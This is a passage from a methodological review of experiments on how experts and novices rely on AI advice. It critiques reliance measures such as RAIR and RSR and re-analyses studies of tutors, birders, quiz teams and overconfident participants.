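| One, so RAIR is 0 or 1 | 9% | 38% |
| Two or more | 89% | 34% |

Two thirds of the experts would have an RAIR that is undefined or based on a single answer. The experiment would need about 25 questions with correct advice, instead of 8, to reduce the share of experts with an undefined RAIR to the novices' 2%.

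RSR has the same weakness when there is little wrong advice. He et al. gave wrong advice on only two of the six questions in each batch, so a person's RSR, when it was defined, could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Within the groups they compared, its standard deviation was 0.43 to 0.47, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for a measure that runs from 0 to 1, so most of these people scored either 0 or 1.

If more accurate experts respond to advice differently from less accurate ones, the result can be distorted by pooling everyone's answers, excluding people with undefined ratios, or giving those people a score of 50%. Suppose half of the experts are right 90% of the time and accept 80% of useful corrections, while the other half are right 80% of the time and accept 40%. The average expert then accepts 60%.

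| Method | Experts' estimated RAIR |
|---|---|
| True average per person | 0.60 |
| Pool all answers | 0.53 |
| Exclude undefined ratios | 0.56 |
| Replace undefined ratios with 50% | 0.54 |

Pooling gives a figure that is too low because the weaker experts make twice as many mistakes and so count twice as much. Exclusion removes 43% of the stronger experts but only 17% of the weaker ones. Substitution lowers the stronger experts' average toward 50%.

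The pooled figure correctly gives the share of useful corrections that experts as a group accept, so a hospital could use it to estimate how many errors the AI will fix. But it doesn't describe how a typical expert responds. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, a researcher who pools them still has to account for this when calculating the uncertainty.

A *multilevel model*, such as the trial-level models above, is usually better. It estimates how a group responds and how much its members vary, and it weights each person's answers by how much information they contain, so researchers don't have to drop anyone or invent a score for them. If acceptance rates in the group average 50% with a standard deviation of about 22 points, the model would estimate an RAIR of about 0.60, rather than 1, for someone who accepted their only useful correction, and about 0.83 for someone who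 accepted eight out of eight.

The model does not automatically correct the bias in the table, because the weaker experts still provide most of the answers. It must also include each person's skill as a predictor, preferably measured on a separate set of questions so that the same luck doesn't affect both the skill score and the answers being analyzed. It can then estimate how experts of different skill respond to corrections. For an expert who made no mistakes, the estimate comes entirely from other people of similar skill, and only more questions can show whether that expert would have accepted a correction.

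## What experiments comparing experts and novices have found

Most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from studying novices. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 involved novices and two involved people with experience of the subject or of AI, so the review seems to have classed no experiment as including both groups.

The review left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so it may miss medical studies that compare junior and senior doctors on accuracy alone. In the experiments it included, explanations and other aids improved appropriate reliance in 7, worsened it in 5 and had no clear effect in 6.

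A few experiments compare people who differ in skill, or at least in how skilled they think they are. They group participants by job, test results, performance in a quiz tournament or self-assessment.

### Trained tutors and online participants

*AI Knows Best?* reports a "paradox of expertise". Online participants with no tutoring background followed an AI's advice and became more accurate, while trained tutors often overrode correct advice and missed much of the benefit. The figures below come from the September 2025 version. The January 2026 revision, presented at a learning analytics conference, draws the same conclusions in its abstract.

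The 47 tutors and 48 online participants read messages in which a tutor praised a student who had just solved a math problem. They judged whether the praise was effective, meaning roughly that it was specific and credited the student's effort rather than ability. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the right answers. Everyone took a short training module, then judged 20 messages in each of five conditions: no AI, a label from GPT-4, the label with its written reasoning, the label with highlighted words, and all three.

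The AI was right on 16 of the 20 messages in every condition. Participants saw its advice together with the message and answered once, so their baseline comes from a different set of messages. The table averages the four conditions with AI.

| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy gain | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |
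| Final-answer overreliance without AI | 52% | 54% |
| Final-answer overreliance with AI | 70% | 80% |
| Final-answer underreliance without AI | 25% | 22% |
| Final-answer underreliance with AI | 18% | 11% |

Judged by their accuracy, the tutors weren't experts. Without AI, they scored slightly lower than the online participants, a difference well within chance (p = 0.45). Calling every message effective would have been right 65% of the time, and neither group did much better than that. The groups also differed in age, with the tutors averaging 22 and the online participants 39. At most, the experiment compares people with and without a credential.

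The online participants gained twice as much from AI as the tutors, but the difference is only about 2 points and isn't significant (p = 0.34). The data are compatible with anything from the tutors gaining 2 points more to the online participants gaining 6 points more. The paper does find that the groups differ significantly (p = 0.02) in overall accuracy across all five conditions, including the one without AI.

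More than half of the overreliance in final answers was present before participants saw any advice. With AI, overreliance rose by 18 points for tutors and 26 for online participants, while underreliance fell by 7 and 12 points, respectively. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts each difference between the groups at about 1.7 standard errors (p = 0.09 for overreliance and 0.08 for underreliance), so the online participants probably followed the AI more.

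The published averages allow an estimate of whether they also followed the advice more wisely. Without AI, tutors were wrong on 25% of the messages that the AI got right, and with AI they were wrong on 18%, so the advice fixed about 28% of the mistakes it could have fixed. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

| Estimated from the averages | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
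| Messages on which only the AI was right | 20% | 18% |
| Messages on which only the person was right | 10% | 9% |
| Right advice accepted (RAIR) | 28% | 52% |
| Wrong advice accepted (100% − RSR) | 37% | 56% |

The first two rows are nearly the same for both groups. This is unusual and valuable because unequal baselines can't have created the difference between the groups. The last two rows suggest that neither group could tell right advice from wrong. If anything, both accepted wrong advice more readily. This is not so surprising, because people working alone were right on only about half of the messages the AI got wrong, which is no better than guessing on a yes/no question, and people give up guesses easily. The estimates are rough because they compare different messages and each condition had only four with wrong advice.

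On these figures, the tutors switched to the AI's answer in about 31% of disagreements and the online participants in about 53%. The AI was about 10 points more accurate than the tutors, so switching 22 points more often would have added about 2 points to the tutors' accuracy, which is the whole difference in gain between the groups. The paradox arises because the online participants were more willing to follow an AI that happened to be more accurate than either group.

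### Whether the tutors needed different explanations

The tutoring experiment had the conditions needed to test explanations, including one that showed only the AI's label. Across both groups, written reasoning raised overreliance and lowered underreliance (p = 0.004 for each) but had no significant effect on accuracy, which is the pattern expected if the reasoning persuaded people to accept the AI's label whether or not it was right. Highlighting had no significant effect on any of these measures. People spent 6 or 7 seconds on a message with the label alone and 10 to 13 seconds on one with an explanation.

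The paper doesn't report whether these effects differed between the groups, but its averages give an idea.

| Change in accuracy from adding | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | About +2 points | About +0.6 points |
| Highlighting | About +0.4 points | About +2 points |

Each difference between professionals and lay people in this table is under 2 points, with a standard error of about the same size. That is too uncertain to conclude that professionals weigh arguments while lay people look at colors. With 95 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 5 points or more between the groups' explanation effects.

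The paper also compares the groups separately in each condition. Online participants were significantly more accurate than tutors with highlighting (p = 0.006) and with both explanations (p = 0.04), but not with the label alone (p = 0.10) or with written reasoning (p = 0.35). These results don't show that written reasoning closes the gap between tutors and lay people, because a gap can be significant in one condition and not in another without differing between the two.

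### Birders with correct and incorrect explanations

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI means explainable AI), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) measured expertise directly by testing 136 people on six birds. Most participants came from birding and conservation groups and a filtered online panel. A clustering algorithm divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on the test, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Because the test was separate from the main task, regression to the mean doesn't distort the comparison.

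In the main task, participants identified 12 birds, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and could then change their own answer. The AI identified six of the birds correctly. For some participants, the explanation was a written description of the features that supposedly identified the species. Others saw the three most similar pictures from the AI's training data, without species names. The explanation was incorrect for half of the AI's right answers and half of its wrong ones. A description was incorrect if it contained a factual error about the species the AI had named, and a set of pictures was incorrect if at least two of them showed other species.

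Because all of the advice came with an explanation, the experiment can show whether people respond differently to good and bad explanations, but not whether explained advice works better than advice alone.

| | Experts, text | Experts, pictures | Non-experts, text | Non-experts, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 48.2% | 45.8% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy with advice | 56.9% | 55.4% | 45.8% | 43.0% |
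| Accuracy gain | 8.7 points | 9.5 points | 39.6 points | 34.7 points |
| Gain from always copying the AI | 1.8 points | 4.2 points | 43.8 points | 41.7 points |

Non-experts gained about four times as much as experts, a clear case of a difference created by baselines. Without advice, these groups were about 40 points apart, compared with 25 for the invented novice and expert. If everyone had behaved identically by copying the AI, the difference in gain would have been even larger than the one observed, as the bottom row shows.

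Morrison and colleagues also report that experts achieved complementarity and non-experts did not. Experts could not have done so by copying the AI, which would have left them at 50% accuracy. Non-experts had little chance of achieving it. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they were right and the AI wrong on only 3% or 4% of the birds, so even perfect judgment about when to follow the AI would have raised their accuracy to only about 54%. For experts, that limit was about 73%.

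### Did expertise change the response to explanations?

The paper's main claim about how expertise changes the effect of explanations concerns cases where the AI's advice was right. According to its statistical models, a correct explanation made non-experts more likely to correct a mistake but did little for experts. This difference between the groups is borderline significant for text (p = 0.05) and slightly clearer for pictures (p = 0.03).

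The paper's averages show a milder contrast, with correct pictures raising RAIR by 26 points among non-experts (p = 0.01) and by 16 points among experts (p = 0.10). In the model, however, correct pictures have almost exactly zero effect on experts. The two results would be consistent if the model counted every case of correct advice, including those in which the person was right from the start. In those cases there is no mistake to correct, so including them would make experts look unresponsive.

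The published coefficients support this reading. They imply that experts who saw pictures had roughly a 30% chance of accepting correct advice and little more than a 40% chance of keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong. If those rates applied only to cases where the expert and the AI disagreed, the experts' accuracy could hardly have risen by more than a point, but it rose by 9.5. The reported moderation may therefore come partly from the experts' higher baseline, and a model limited to disagreements might show less moderation.

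The paper finds that when the AI's advice was wrong, experts kept their correct answers more often than non-experts did, but this rests on very little data. Only 46 of the non-experts' 636 first answers were correct, and the AI would have contradicted only about half of those. For written explanations, the model of relative self-reliance (RSR) has enormous coefficients with p-values of 0.98, which happens when almost nobody in one of the groups shows the behavior. The paper's finding that expertise did not moderate the effect of explanations on RSR is therefore not evidence for or against moderation.

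When the AI named the wrong species, experts who saw pictures kept their right answers only 29% of the time if the explanation was "correct", meaning that all three pictures showed the species the AI had named, but 57% of the time if it was incorrect (p < 0.01). Morrison and colleagues suggest that three matching pictures look convincing, whereas a mixed set makes experts suspicious. If so, experts use explanations to judge the advice, and an explanation that is faithful to a wrong answer can mislead them.

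The gap may also have arisen because some of the incorrect sets of pictures pointed to the correct species. In one case the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three pictures showed Tennessee warblers. An expert who had recognized the bird would have seen their own answer confirmed. The correct and incorrect explanations were also paired with different birds, about ten for each combination, and some birds are easier to identify confidently than others. Written descriptions produced no comparable effect among experts.

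The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, from "might be" to "definitely", and found no effect on reliance in either group. They contrast this with a mammogram study by Calisto and colleagues, in which the best tone depended on the radiologist's experience. Calisto and colleagues did not record the radiologists' initial answers, so their results can show that tone affected performance, but not whether it changed how radiologists treated right and wrong advice.

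### Strong and weak quiz teams

The players in *AI, Take the Wheel* were all experienced, so the experiment can compare stronger and weaker experts but has no novices. In two tournaments, 23 quiz players formed nine teams, and each team worked with two AI systems at a time. On the questions relevant here, a team agreed on an answer, saw each system's answer, confidence and explanation, and then settled on a final answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, the teams' initial answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. One of their AI systems picked at random was right 59% of the time.

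The paper concludes that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Teams in the middle best balanced accepting and rejecting the AI's help, while some strong teams rejected too much and some weak ones accepted too much. This is plausible, but it rests on very few errors. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one in about 11 of 666 cases, and failed to adopt a right answer in about 39 of 998 (3.9%). Across nine teams, that averages about one error of the first kind and four of the second per team. With only nine teams, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

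Before each round of the tournament, weaker teams had first choice of AI partners, to keep the games close. If they chose well, they had better advice than the stronger teams, so the two groups' reliance on that advice isn't directly comparable.

The error rates are low partly because of what the paper counts. In 604 of the 666 cases in which a team was right at first, at least one of the two AI systems agreed with it. In the other 62, teams gave up their right answer 13% of the time. Similarly, in 820 of the 998 cases in which a team needed help and could have had it, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in the one it had. Those teams missed the right answer only 1% of the time, compared with 17% for teams that were confident in a wrong answer.

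A difference in confidence could make strong teams look stubborn even if they weren't. Suppose a strong team is confident in 40% of its wrong answers and a weak team in 10%, and both respond to help at the average rate for their level of confidence. The strong team would miss about 7% of the available right answers and the weak team about 3%. To find out whether strong teams trust themselves too much, researchers would have to compare strong and weak teams that were equally confident.

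About 20 of the 39 missed answers came from 31 cases in which one AI system repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one. The paper reports that high-skill teams are particularly prone to this false confirmation, but also that high-skill players are better calibrated than low-skill ones. Both could be true, since someone can judge their own knowledge well in general and still be misled when an AI agrees with them. However, 31 cases are too few to compare teams.

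Every piece of advice came with an explanation, so the researchers could not measure the effect of adding one. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The researchers did not assign those explanations at random or report the figure separately by team skill.

### People who overestimate themselves

People's beliefs about their own ability may matter more than their actual ability. He et al. tested this in their experiment with logic questions by comparing people who had underestimated, correctly estimated or overestimated their score on the first six questions.

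| First six questions | Guessed too low | Guessed correctly | Guessed too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with advice | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI and do worse as a result. But grouping people by whether they overestimate themselves has the same problem as grouping them by final accuracy. If everyone had guessed that they got four out of six right, the overestimators would be the people who got three or fewer right, and the table would look much the same even if self-assessment affected no one.

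The six new questions that people answered after the tutorial may still support part of the conclusion. By then, people who had overestimated themselves were about as accurate as people who had underestimated themselves. But the overestimators matched the AI's answer on 57% of the new questions and the underestimators on 70%, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. Their switch fractions were 36% and 48%, a difference in the same direction but less certain.

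The tendency to go along with the AI therefore seems to last from one set of questions to the next, and it seems weaker in people who overestimate their own answers. The two groups showed no sign of a lasting difference in how well they chose between their own answers and the AI's. On the new questions, people who had overestimated themselves accepted fewer useful corrections but kept more of their own right answers. The tutorial may have affected the two groups differently, so repeating the comparison among people who never saw it would be a cleaner test.

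Half of the participants saw an explanation that highlighted the passages with the most influence on the AI. The highlighting made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy, overall or among people who had guessed too high. Only 28% of those who saw it called it helpful or very helpful, and the rest thought it helped slightly at most.

Overconfidence also differs from low skill. The experiment reports accuracy with advice but not before it, so we can't tell from the published averages whether people who overestimated themselves were worse at logic or only worse at using the AI. Caplin and colleagues, in their photograph experiment, and Martin, in his analysis of radiologists, handled this better by using split sampling.

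### The experiments side by side

None of these experiments directly tested whether adding an explanation to an AI's answer helps experts more or less than novices. The tutoring experiment could have tested this, but its paper reports no such test, and its two groups were equally skilled. The groups in the bird experiment differed widely in skill, but there was no condition in which participants saw only the AI's answer. The radiologists in the analyses by Yu and colleagues and by Martin saw no explanations.

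| | *AI Knows Best?* | Morrison and colleagues | *AI, Take the Wheel* | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judging tutors' praise | Identifying birds | Quiz questions | Logic questions |
| How groups were defined | Trained tutors or online participants | Separate test on six birds | Team's skill at answering, all players experienced | Guess of own score, too low or too high |
| Baseline accuracy | 70% and 71% | Experts 46–48%, non-experts 6–8% | 43% on average | Not reported |
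| AI accuracy | 80% | 50% | 59% for a random pick of a team's two systems | 67% |
| Protocol | Concurrent, with a separate set of questions without AI | Two-stage | Two-stage | Two-stage |
| Measures | Accuracy, final-answer over- and underreliance | Accuracy, RAIR, RSR | Accuracy, missed help, right answers given up | Accuracy, agreement, switching, RAIR, RSR |
| Explanation effect by group | Not tested, and small in both groups | No condition with advice alone | No condition with advice alone | None found among people who guessed too high |
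| What the figures support | Online participants probably followed the AI more, without judging it better | Matching pictures made wrong advice more convincing to experts | Confident teams rejected far more help than unsure ones | People who guessed too high agreed less with the AI on new questions |
| What they can't settle | Whether skill matters, since the groups were equally accurate | Whether experts resist wrong advice better than non-experts | Whether stronger teams use AI better or worse | Whether overestimating oneself leads to worse use of advice |
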